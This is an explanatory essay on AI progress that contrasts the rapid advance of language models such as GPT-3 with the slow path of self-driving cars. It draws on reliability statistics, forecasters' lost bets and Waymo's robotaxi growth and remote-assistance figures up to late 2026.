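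A bug in OpenAI's filter had also left some test questions in the training text, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues checked the affected tests and found that most scores hardly changed when they removed the overlapping questions.

Researchers who met to discuss GPT-3 found it remarkable that its abilities had come merely from a larger model and more data, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

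### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 is a different kind of evidence because its success came mainly from a better design. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. In CASP, a contest held every two years, research groups predict shapes that laboratories have found but not yet published. The main score, GDT_TS, is roughly the percentage of the chain that a prediction puts close to its true position.

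AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 at CASP14, whose organisers announced the results on 30 November 2020. The assessors also ranked the groups by how far their predictions scored above the average, summed across all the proteins. AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 on this measure, and the runner-up, David Baker's group at the University of Washington, scored 90.8.

The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, called the improvement "nothing short of staggering". AlphaFold 2 made the best prediction for 88 of 97 proteins, whereas its predecessor had done so for about a third at the previous contest. For some proteins, AlphaFold 2 scored almost 90 while the next best method scored about 20, a score that indicates a nonsense prediction. AlQuraishi had expected progress like this to take about another decade.

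Unlike GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 still needed labelled data. It learned from protein shapes that laboratories had worked out over decades, at great expense. DeepMind had replaced the 2018 design with an entirely different network trained end to end. Baker's group had also improved, and its second-placed method was more accurate than the first AlphaFold. Deep learning was advancing quickly in more than one laboratory, at least in this field.

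### How the sceptics responded

Piekniewski followed OpenAI closely but gave its language models little credit. In *AI circus, mid 2019 update* (Piekniewski, 2019), he granted that GPT-2's text looked reasonable but could not see how anyone would use it "for anything beyond amusement". He also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as admitting that the company had no idea how it would earn revenue. By November he was calling GPT-2 a "gibberish manufacturing machine". His doubts about its usefulness were fair, since Radford and colleagues had said much the same. But he judged the model by what it could do in 2019 and ignored the evidence that larger versions did better.

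His next year-end review, *AI Update, Late 2020* (Piekniewski, 2020), discussed AlphaFold 2 but did not mention GPT-3. Piekniewski said he was no expert on proteins but "highly" doubted that DeepMind had solved protein folding, because it appears to be NP-hard. No known fast method is guaranteed to solve every possible case of an NP-hard problem. However, AlphaFold 2 only had to make accurate predictions for proteins that exist in nature, and CASP had tested those predictions. A stronger reason to question the word "solved" was that the program predicted final shapes without explaining how proteins fold.

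He also noted that DeepMind had spent $649 million in 2019, and left readers to decide whether its results were still impressive at that price. The spending matters for whether investors would stay, but it does not show that progress had stalled. He still expected a winter once everyone realised that self-driving cars were not coming soon. In May 2021, *Ai mid 2021. Self driving car meets reality* (Piekniewski, 2021) described the pandemic as "largely deflating the AI hype train", but private investment in AI roughly doubled that year.

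In June 2020, within weeks of the GPT-3 paper, The Economist judged that language systems had only a shallow appearance of understanding. OpenAI did not let selected outsiders try the model until July. That month, MIT Technology Review ran the headline *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*.

In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubted that GPT-3 was an important step towards general intelligence and argued that nobody could really trust its output. OpenAI had refused them access, so another researcher, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran 157 tests for them. They published the tests as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. In one test, where a host wants to move a dining table through a doorway that is too narrow, GPT-3 suggested cutting the door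 in half with a table saw.

The tests showed that GPT-3 could write fluently about a situation while completely misunderstanding it, but left open whether a larger model would make the same mistakes. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, replied that these were really mistakes about language and that ten times more data would fix them.

A few of the old questions were put to GPT-3 again in March 2022, in *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. When asked to explain a meaningless correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets, GPT-3 had once produced nonsense about corn and krill. This time, every answer was that there was no known reason for the correlation. One explanation, suggested by the post's title, was that OpenAI had corrected particular answers by hand. But by then the company had also begun training its models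 on human feedback, which could have improved them more generally. The retest is therefore weak support for Downes's expectation that more data would be enough.

### What the results refuted and what they left standing

GPT-3 was the same kind of system as GPT-2, trained with more data and computing power, and it did many things that GPT-2 could not. This improvement is enough to refute the claim that progress had stalled. In 2022, the independent writer Gwern wrote in *Scaling hypothesis revisited* that "the curves have not bent".

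François Chollet's milder view, that returns were diminishing on tasks such as vision and speech, holds up better, because none of these systems was a test of either. Brown and colleagues expected that scaling up text prediction alone would eventually reach its limits, and suggested adding human feedback, reinforcement learning and images. Later developers did all three, so the progress after 2020 does not show what larger models alone would have achieved.

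The results also left the problem of rare cases unsolved. Loss is an average over all the words in a text, so a network can lower it while still failing on unusual ones. Piekniewski had made a similar point about cars in May 2019, writing that a network trained to reduce its total error may "completely wash corner cases out" because there are so few of them. GPT-3 got about one in seven LAMBADA passages wrong even when given examples, an error rate far too high for a self-driving car.

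As of December 2026, language-model systems can often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies, but they are still not fully reliable, even on simple questions.

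## Why driving lagged while language models advanced

In 2022 and 2023 one leading self-driving company closed and another lost its permits, while OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT gained users faster than any earlier consumer application. Both technologies relied on deep learning. The best explanation for the difference is that a car has to handle almost every situation safely at the first attempt, whereas a chatbot can make frequent mistakes and still be useful. Whether driving is a warning about AI in general therefore depends on how many other tasks require the same reliability, and by 2026 software and mathematics had turned out mostly not to require it.

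### The slump of 2022 and 2023

In *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars*, Oreskovic (2022) reported on 18 October that 14 self-driving technology companies had lost an average of 81% of their market value since going public. Velodyne, which made lidar sensors, was down 95%. Oreskovic wrote that the next thing to watch was whether a large technology company or carmaker would give up.

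Eight days later Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which had employed more than 2,000 people that July. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Its finance chief said the company would have waited more than five years for a return, and its chief executive, Jim Farley, said the work needed billions more (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022, *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI*). Argo had considered a stock-market listing 18 months earlier but now could not find other investors. Ford had promised a robotaxi service for 2021, then for 2022. It now put its money into driver assistance, which it thought more achievable in the near term.

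Share prices and startup investment fell in most industries that year, so part of the slump was not specific to self-driving cars. But investors still funded other kinds of AI. The newsletter in which Oreskovic announced the self-driving winter also reported that the image-generator company Stability AI had raised $101 million and Jasper, which sold AI-written marketing copy, had raised $125 million.

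OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November, five weeks after Argo closed. It had 57 million users by the end of December, according to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023). The bank UBS estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users in January, as Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reported.

Cruise's crisis began on 2 October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and fled, and a driverless Cruise car then dragged her 20 feet, according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023). On 24 October the state suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a safety driver. The main grounds, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented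 information about their safety. The company had failed to disclose full details of the collision, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*. Cruise soon stopped running driverless cars in the rest of the country too.

The suspension was partly a punishment for Cruise's conduct, so it does not reflect the technology alone. But the dragging was a good example of an edge case, because very little driving data would include a person trapped under the car.

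Marcus wrote about the suspension that week, citing Filip Piekniewski's tally that about $100 billion had gone into driverless cars, six companies had gone out of business and three were struggling. Marcus still expected driverless cars eventually, but thought they needed an AI that could reason. He said this was probably also true of AI agents that could organise people's lives, which he thought might arrive only in the time of "our grandchildren or their children". Within three years, companies were selling agents that handled email and shopping.

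### The reliability argument

The most widely discussed explanation of the gap is *Humans are very reliable agents* (Vance, 2022), which argues that researchers usually judge a neural network by its average performance, while a self-driving car has to match human drivers in the worst cases.

Suppose a system makes ten decisions a mile and gets 99.9% of them right, about the top score on a standard test of reading handwritten digits.

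10 decisions per mile × 0.001 errors per decision = 0.01 errors per mile

A self-driving system that makes a mistake every 100 miles drives 99% of miles without one. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash every 100 million miles. If every mistake were fatal, the system would need to make a million times fewer mistakes to match that record, which means driving 99.999999% of miles without one. Engineers call each 9 in such a figure a "nine" of reliability, so this system is six nines short.

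Vance assumed 100 decisions a mile, which makes the standard ten times stricter. She cited text-generating models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that had reached about 99.997% reliability, and estimated that human drivers were about 100,000 times more reliable.

Ordinary tests cannot measure reliability at this level. The digit test has 10,000 images, so a network that errs once in a million images and one that errs once in a billion would probably both get a perfect score, if the test had no ambiguous images.

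Several readers objected that most driving mistakes are not fatal, because the driver has time to correct them. This is a serious problem for the calculation, which compares all of a network's errors with only the fatal errors of people. If the car that errs every 100 miles recovered from all but one in 10,000 of its mistakes, it would crash once in a million miles. Americans have a reported crash about every 526,000 miles, according to figures in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). A car with fairly unreliable perception could therefore crash less often than people do if it were very good at recovering.

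Drivers recover from surprises partly by being cautious. They slow down when they see something strange ahead, before working out what it is. A car can do the same if its software detects when its predictions are uncertain, but Vance's readers disagreed about how well neural networks could do that. In 2018, Uber's software kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg but did not respond to that uncertainty by slowing the car.

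A century of improvements to roads and vehicles also contributed to human drivers' safety record. Self-driving cars benefit from these improvements too, but engineers designed the improvements around the mistakes people tend to make, and a neural network may make different ones.

These objections narrow the gap that Vance's figures suggest, but they do not close it. A car that would crash every thousand miles can still complete a 20-mile demonstration drive perfectly. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, had what he called a perfect ride in a Google test car around 2014, and thought the technology was very close.

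### Why safety is hard to prove

A company that reaches the human standard also has trouble showing it. If a fleet's true death rate is r per mile, the probability of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). When that probability is only 5%, a clean record is good evidence that the true rate is below r. Since e^(−3) is about 5%, this gives what statisticians call the rule of three:

miles needed ≈ 3 ÷ rate

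American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that it was as safe as human drivers, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to do this. If one person died during the test, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

A clean record of that length shows only that the cars are probably no worse than people. Kalra and Paddock found that it takes much longer to show that the cars are better. The second row is calculated for cars that are 20% safer and a test with an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

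| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than people's, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Rate lower than people's | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are very rare. The objection does not affect Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles, which they calculated differently.

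They concluded that test driving alone could not prove cars safe before they were sold, and that companies would also need simulations, focused tests of hardware and software, and small pilot services. Even then, some uncertainty would remain.

The difficulty of proving safety helps explain why careful companies expanded slowly, but it does not explain why the cars missed their launch dates. Waymo began carrying the public without safety drivers in 2020, long before it could have driven 275 million miles, so nobody was holding it to that standard. A company with a small fleet can learn within a few million miles whether its cars have too many minor crashes, but a company that puts thousands of cars on the road is still partly guessing how many people they will kill.

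OpenAI had no comparable problem because it could release ChatGPT to millions of people, learn from them what went wrong, and train the next version to do better.

### Costly errors and hidden difficulties

In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar point about the culture of machine learning. They observed that the technique had been used most in areas such as advertising and product recommendations, where failures do little harm, so researchers had got used to calling a problem solved once a program did well on a laboratory test. In most engineering, a product takes another five or ten years to reach the mass market after a successful prototype, and they wrote that "the last 10% is 90% of the effort."

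Vance's work at McDonald's is useful evidence because it involved language, the area where deep learning was advancing fastest. McDonald's did not let the language model write any text, because an offensive remark to a customer could embarrass the company. People approved every line of dialogue in advance. When mistakes had serious consequences, language models were held back much as cars were, which suggests that the consequences of errors matter more than whether a network handles images or words.

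Mistakes in driving are also harder to undo. A chatbot's user can reject a bad answer and ask for another, but a car that has pulled out in front of a truck can't try again. The car has to act within a fraction of a second, with nobody checking its decision first.

Rare events make this worse. As Stefan Seltz-Axmacher argued when his trucking company closed in 2020, a fleet has to drive further and further to collect examples of the situations it still can't handle. *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023) adds that engineers do not know in advance what those situations are. Each solved problem exposes the next one. A car has to stay in its lane before it can drive far enough to encounter windblown rubbish, and it has to handle rubbish without stopping before it can reach many fire scenes. By 2023 people were putting traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars to disable them, and a Cruise car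 had driven into wet concrete. Early forecasts could easily be too optimistic even though the cars were improving quickly.

Some of these surprises also affect language models, whose users constantly ask for things nobody planned for. But a surprising question to a chatbot usually produces, at worst, a bad answer.

### Hardware, regulation and cost

Language models improved largely because companies made them bigger. OpenAI's GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2. Such growth is harder to achieve in a car, whose computer has to answer immediately, so it cannot depend on a distant data centre, and draws power from the battery. A 100-watt computer would use 1 kilowatt-hour over ten hours of driving, about 2% of a 55 kilowatt-hour battery. A computer with 100 times the capacity and the same efficiency would empty that battery in five and a half hours, even with the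 car standing still.

Limited computing power in cars probably slowed progress, but it is unlikely to be the main reason driving lagged. If a much larger network had been enough to solve driving, a company could have demonstrated this by putting more computers in a few test cars, even if they shortened the cars' range.

Regulation explains less of the delay before 2023 than companies' supporters sometimes suggest. Arizona placed few restrictions on testing, and Cruise postponed its 2019 launch because it could not validate its own cars. After the San Francisco accident, though, California took all of Cruise's driverless cars off its roads in one day. OpenAI needed no permit to launch ChatGPT, and no agency could have withdrawn it so easily. Kalra and Paddock also expected uncertainty about safety to cause liability problems, and suggested sharing that liability among developers, insurers,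 governments and consumers during pilot projects.

Language models are also cheaper to expand than robotaxi services, because another user needs some computing time, while another robotaxi needs a car, sensors, cleaning and somewhere to park. This helps explain how ChatGPT could reach 100 million people in two months. But it explains little of the original delay in self-driving cars, because companies struggled to make even a few of them safe enough.

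The harm caused by errors is the most important of these explanations, because the others would matter much less without it. If crashes were harmless, companies could deploy cars freely and quickly collect examples of rare events. A small, unreliable network might be good enough, and regulators would have little reason to intervene.

### Christiano's lost bets

In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, bet at even odds that people would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed that he made about a dozen similar bets. He put the probability at 60% in April 2016, but by 2018 his estimate had fallen below 50%.

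By July 2023 Phoenix was the only city that clearly qualified. Cruise and Waymo also carried passengers elsewhere, but often only from a waiting list or only at night. Christiano accepted that he had lost. Looking back, he thought 30% to 40% would have been a reasonable estimate in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as bad as 60%.

He concluded that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" was much larger than he had expected, and hard to see from scores on academic tests. He also decided to give more weight to sceptics who could not say exactly what would go wrong. The few people he had talked to who worked on self-driving cars had thought 50% was crazy.

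But he rejected the broader conclusion that reliability would hold back AI in most jobs, because he thought it relied too much on one example. Driving is an unusual task even for people. Most of it is easy, and the hard part is staying alert enough to avoid a mistake in a rare dangerous moment. Software engineers, by contrast, can think before they act, test their code and correct it.

His forecast for AI in general therefore changed only a little. He gave about a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. He said experience with self-driving cars had made him more cautious, but not enough to go below 30%.

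He also noted that in 2016 he had spent 10 to 20 hours studying self-driving cars, and the people building them thought he was too optimistic. By 2023 he had spent thousands of hours on advanced AI, and the researchers he most respected in that field thought his 30% was too low. This is a reasonable basis for treating the two forecasts differently, though people who choose to work on advanced AI may be more optimistic about it than others to begin with.

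### Karpathy's march of nines

Karpathy took the analogy more seriously, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that driving was the source of many of his intuitions about AI (Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). He described progress as a "march of nines", in which a demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and each further nine takes as much work as the last. He said his team got through two or three nines in about five years at Tesla.

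At that rate, the six nines missing from the example above would take another 10 to 15 years. This is a rough illustration, because Karpathy did not say what he was measuring. Even so, his account is more hopeful than Seltz-Axmacher's, in which each improvement takes far more effort than the last. If every nine takes equal effort, steady work makes the system ten times more reliable at regular intervals.

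Karpathy thought serious software had the same problem as driving. A mistake can leak the personal data of hundreds of millions of people, so the potential harm is even less limited than in a car crash. He thought AI agents were about a decade away from being able to work like a human employee or intern.

Patel raised several objections:

- **Basic understanding.** Self-driving teams spent years building software that could perceive the world and cope with slightly unfamiliar scenes. Newer AI models already have much of this ability, so putting them into a new job might be more like taking a working robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy was not sure how much the models really provided, and said they still had many gaps.
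- **Speed.** A car has to respond at once, which limits the size of its network, while most office work can wait. Karpathy thought this was roughly right, but said that serving huge numbers of users would also put limits on speed.
- **Cost.** Running another copy of a model is far cheaper than building another car. Karpathy agreed, saying that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world".

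Patel also pointed out that the comparison could favour driving. By his figures, people make a driving mistake about every seven years. An equally reliable coding agent would still make mistakes much more often than that, because it works so much faster than a person.

Karpathy did not regard driving as finished either. He told Patel that robotaxis were few and uneconomical, and that remote staff helped them more than passengers might expect. He thought companies had in some sense only moved the human out of sight, though he said he did not know how Waymo's system worked. But in June of that year, according to Electrek, he had said that self-driving was "definitely going to succeed".

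### Driving as a warning about general AI

Posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers worry about advanced AI, have used driving as evidence that human-level AI is not close. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance* quotes Karpathy's interview and says that self-driving cars were deployed about as widely as five or even ten years earlier. That was wrong, because Waymo opened its driverless service to the public only in October 2020 and, according to Electrek, was completing hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week with more than 1,000 vehicles by June 2025. The post was right that robotaxis were nowhere near replacing human drivers on a large scale.

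A better version of the argument starts from what driving requires. *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?* (2022) suggests that driving anywhere may be as hard as general intelligence, because the car has to predict how all the people around it will react to one another. If so, the lack of a car that can drive anywhere is good evidence that nobody has yet built an AI with every human ability. Rodney Brooks made a similar argument in 2019. But driving would then also be one of the last tasks for AI to master, so slow progress on it would be a poor guide to how soon AI could do easier tasks.

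In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor criticised deep learning researchers for assuming that success in one area would carry over to another, when perception, judgement and predicting people's behaviour are very different problems. That is a good reason not to infer from the success of image generators that self-driving cars will work. It also means that delays in self-driving cars are weak evidence that AI will take longer than expected to succeed at mathematics.

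*The AI Progress Paradox* made the more specific prediction that larger models would probably not soon be able to do long, open-ended work. It noted that the successes of language models up to 2023 involved tasks that a qualified person could do in a few minutes, without background information or revision. But it warned that models could master particular tasks unexpectedly quickly.

### What AI agents could do by 2026

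Language models went well beyond short tasks. In *Import AI 458*, Jack Clark (2026) lists a silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, gold a year later, new proofs written jointly with mathematicians in 2025, and Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that found previously unknown flaws in software. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in the examples he chose, but the achievements are real. By December 2026, AI agents were also completing long software projects and AI had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while robotaxis still served only parts of some cities.

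These successes fit Christiano's account better than Karpathy's. Mathematics and software are hard, but they often allow a system to check its work and try again. A computer can verify a formal proof line by line, and a programmer can confirm a suspected flaw by triggering it on a test machine. Suppose an agent solves a problem in only 30% of its attempts, but a checker always recognises a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is:

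1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

An agent that usually fails can therefore be very useful, though its failures waste some computing time. A car that handled a junction safely 30% of the time would be worthless, however many times it tried.

The advantage shrinks when results are hard to check. A program can pass all its tests and still have a security hole that nobody thought to test for, which is the kind of mistake Karpathy had in mind. Driving is a better guide to work that is hard to check, and an even better guide to surgery, where a surgeon can't operate ten times and keep the best result. Vance estimated that an AI would have to get at least 99.999998% of its critical decisions right to match the death rate of cosmetic surgeons.

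## Learned driving and the growth of robotaxis, 2023–2026

Waymo's cars had driven fewer than a million miles without a human driver by the end of 2022, and 271 million by September 2026. Over the same years, trained networks replaced much of the planning code that engineers had written by hand. Companies now disagree mainly about what a car needs besides the network. Tesla relies on cameras without detailed maps, while Waymo also uses lidar, radar, maps and a separate system that checks every planned path. Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers in the same areas, but there is still little evidence on deaths, and it is unclear whether the service can make money.

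### Tesla, Wayve and Waabi

In 2018 Andrej Karpathy's Software 2.0, the idea of replacing hand-written code with neural networks, was still only a plan for most of the car's software. Tesla carried it out with version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which reached customers widely in early 2024. According to the release notes, a single end-to-end network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. The cars have no lidar and don't need a detailed map of a city before driving there. Version 12 still relied mainly on an attentive driver to catch its mistakes in customers' cars, so it was a Level 2 system despite the name Full Self-Driving.

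Wayve, a London startup founded in 2017, pursued end-to-end driving when most of the industry had given up on it. Wayve wants to license one network to many carmakers, so the network has to work with different vehicles and sensors, and it does not depend on detailed maps. In 2024 the company raised more than $1 billion in a round led by SoftBank. Nissan plans to combine Wayve's software with lidar in a driver-assistance system, so end-to-end driving is not limited to cameras.

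The Toronto company Waabi began with self-driving trucks and does much of its training and testing in simulation. Its founder, Raquel Urtasun, had been chief scientist of Uber's self-driving unit.

Axios groups the three companies as builders of "AV 2.0", systems the companies say can reason like people. They argue that a network trained as a whole avoids the loss of information between the parts of a modular stack, a loss that can matter most on unfamiliar streets.

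There is also a commercial argument. If better AI can make up for missing sensors and maps, a company can use cheaper cars and enter new cities quickly, without repeating Waymo's 15 years of work. Tesla can also draw on the billions of miles its customers drive each year.

### Waymo's EMMA experiment

Waymo tested a version of this approach itself. Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EMMA*, took Gemini, Google's language model that also accepts images, and trained it further on driving records. EMMA treats driving as a question to answer in text:

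planned path = G(route instruction, past positions, camera video)

G is the retrained Gemini model. The route instruction is a phrase such as "turn left", and the car's past positions are pairs of coordinates written as ordinary text. The model outputs another list of coordinates, which other software converts into steering and braking. EMMA uses no lidar, radar or detailed map. The basic version needs no human labels because it is trained to predict where the car went next in recorded drives, just as a language model is trained to predict the next word.

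EMMA can also write out its reasoning before it gives the path. This reasoning covers the scene, the positions and behavior of important objects, and one of 12 general driving decisions, such as keeping to a low speed. Training on these explanations improved the planning, and the results were about as good when the model gave the path before the explanation. Giving the path first lets a car act without waiting for the explanation, but the similar results also mean that engineers cannot assume the explanation shows how the model chose the path.

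The same model could also detect objects and trace drivable lanes. When Hwang and colleagues trained it on planning, detection and lane tracing together, it improved at all three. It set a record for planning on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and came close to the best systems on Waymo's own collection.

These scores share a weakness that Waymo's ChauffeurNet project exposed in 2018, when the network that best matched recorded human driving drove much worse. Testing how well EMMA drives would require a simulator that generates new camera images after every move, which takes a lot of computation. Hwang and colleagues listed this as an obstacle to using EMMA on the road, along with the model's heavy computing needs and its inability to use lidar or radar. EMMA also relied partly on the older approach, since existing perception and prediction models had identified the important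 objects for its training explanations.

### What Waymo's cars run on

The software in Waymo's cars takes some ideas from EMMA but keeps lidar and radar. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large "foundation model" with two parts for perception. One combines camera, lidar and radar data quickly enough for the car to react. The other is a vision-language model trained with Gemini, which is slower but draws on broader knowledge of the world. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, the fast part may detect no obstacle in that lane, while the slower part can suggest turning round.

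A third part, the decoder, uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to generate a path for the car. During training, an error in the final path can adjust the weights all the way back to the perception network, so Waymo's system is trained end to end by the usual definition. Unlike in a pure end-to-end system, the parts also pass on a description that people can inspect, covering objects, their attributes and the road layout.

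Engineers use that description to check the car's decisions. A separate validation layer in the car can block the planned path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that this layer tests each path against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer also uses AI, so it does not rely only on hand-written rules like those in the cars of 2018.

The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains a large "teacher" and uses its output to train a smaller "student", which keeps much of the teacher's ability. This partly overcomes the limit that a car's computer and battery place on the size of its network. Waymo also uses other versions of the model to run its simulator and to check its driving records for mistakes.

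Waymo has consolidated many small networks into a few large ones because large networks make better use of more data and computing power, which is much the same reason that language-model companies build large models. It still uses detailed maps, but treats them as one more source of information that a new road sign can contradict.

| System | What is learned | Main check | Sensors | Detailed map |
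|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, version 12 | City driving, from images to actions | Human driver | Cameras | No |
| Wayve | Driving, from sensor data to a path | Human driver in the planned Nissan system | Varies by carmaker | No |
| EMMA | Planning, detection and lanes | None; research model | Cameras | No |
| Waymo's cars | Perception, prediction and planning | Validation layer | Cameras, lidar and radar | Yes |

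### Waymo's case against pure end-to-end driving

In August 2026 Waymo argued that AI offers no shortcut to driverless cars. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found them too unsafe for a fleet of its size. He said that even models with trillions of parameters hallucinate.

Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a fault that caused one crash every 10 million miles would cause about one crash a month, but it would almost never show up in a small test fleet.

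Waymo also gave a practical reason. When a single network goes from pixels to steering, engineers have trouble finding out why it made a mistake. A network can learn to output a description of the scene too, as EMMA did, but that description is not necessarily the basis for its decision. Waymo also wants something outside the network that can stop the car.

Thirumalai said the system's view of the road was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with some of them left out. Elon Musk has called lidar a fool's errand, and Waymo's chief executive wished good luck to anyone trying to do without it, according to Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool’s Errand, Waymo’s CEO Says Good Luck* (2026).

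Waymo also used the term "false summit" for the strategy of improving a driver-assistance system until it seems ready to drive alone. This is its best argument against Tesla's approach. An attentive human corrects small problems before they develop, so the company never learns what the car would have done next. Billions of supervised miles are therefore excellent for finding unusual scenes but a poor test of whether a car can handle them alone. Disengagement counts had the same flaw in 2018.

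Waymo has an interest in this dispute, because strict standards would favour it as the company with the longest record. It published no results from its pure end-to-end tests, so outsiders cannot tell how far the systems fell short or whether a larger model would have passed. Its statement is good evidence that Waymo had no pure end-to-end system it trusted in 2026, but weaker evidence that nobody could build one.

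Tesla's driverless crash rate would be more informative, but companies other than Waymo publish few or no figures for their driverless miles, so researchers cannot calculate comparable rates.

### From one city to fourteen

Waymo's growth is easiest to follow in its driverless miles. The table combines figures from *Rise of the machines*, a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026); *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026); and Waymo's two latest safety updates, one from Waymo (2026) and one reported in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026).

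| Date | Total driverless miles |
|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 0.9 million |
| End of 2023 | 10 million |
| End of 2024 | 50 million |
| End of 2025 | 171 million |
| End of March 2026 | More than 220 million |
| Update of September 2026 | 271 million |

Waymo drove about 120 million miles in 2025, three times as many as in 2024. A recall in December 2025 covered about 3,000 of its vehicles, which roughly indicates the size of its fleet.

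On 2 September 2026 Waymo began opening its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage in five areas where it already operated (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The added area was five times that of its entire Phoenix service in October 2020.

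Official figures from California show slower growth. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. This was a record and 50% more than a year earlier, but only 8% above the weekly peak in April. For the third quarter as a whole, rides fell by 3% to 4.08 million. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months and resumed only at the end of July, which probably explains some of the weakness.

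Miles rose by 18% in the same quarter, and most of the additional driving was empty. Cars had no rider on board for 47.9% of their miles, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Dividing miles by rides gives:

33.3 million miles ÷ 4.08 million rides ≈ 8.2 miles per ride

A passenger was in the car for an average of 4.25 of those miles, so Waymo drove nearly two miles for each mile it could charge for. Hubbard suggested that the fleet had grown faster than demand, that cars were preparing for new areas, or that the partial return to freeways had left cars badly distributed. All three causes could be temporary. In August the state had approved a large expansion that added Sacramento and San Diego as markets (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

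Tesla started much later, in June 2025, when it began carrying passengers in Austin with an employee in the front passenger seat. It gave its first rides there without one in January 2026. By late October its Houston service area was about 250 square miles, according to Lambert. The size of a service area is a poor guide to how many cars serve it.

In China, Baidu built its Apollo Go taxi service on its earlier work on the Apollo platform. Baidu reported 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, which put it at a similar scale to Waymo. Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis in Chinese cities. The American crash studies do not cover any of these services.

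### Remote assistance and everyday failures

Waymo's cars still need human help. In California, remote staff assisted stopped cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times per 100 rides and once every 206 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter.

This number is not comparable with Waymo's 2018 disengagement rates, because a car may request remote help just because it cannot determine whether a lane is closed.

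The count does make it possible to test the suspicion, which Filip Piekniewski raised in 2018 and Karpathy repeated more cautiously in 2025, that companies had only moved the driver out of sight. Suppose each stop took a staff member five minutes, which is probably generous:

161,824 stops × 5 minutes ≈ 13,500 hours

Averaged over the quarter's 2,208 hours, about six people at a time could have handled every stop in California, while the cars gave around 44,000 rides a day. The official count may leave out short questions that staff answered while a car was moving, but even several times as many people could not have been driving the fleet.

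An average doesn't show the worst moments, though. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo cars stalled in the streets. Waymo said that its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask staff to confirm, and that a sudden rush of these requests caused delays. A fleet that shares a few advisers can get stuck in many places at once, whereas human drivers can each deal with a dark traffic light on their own.

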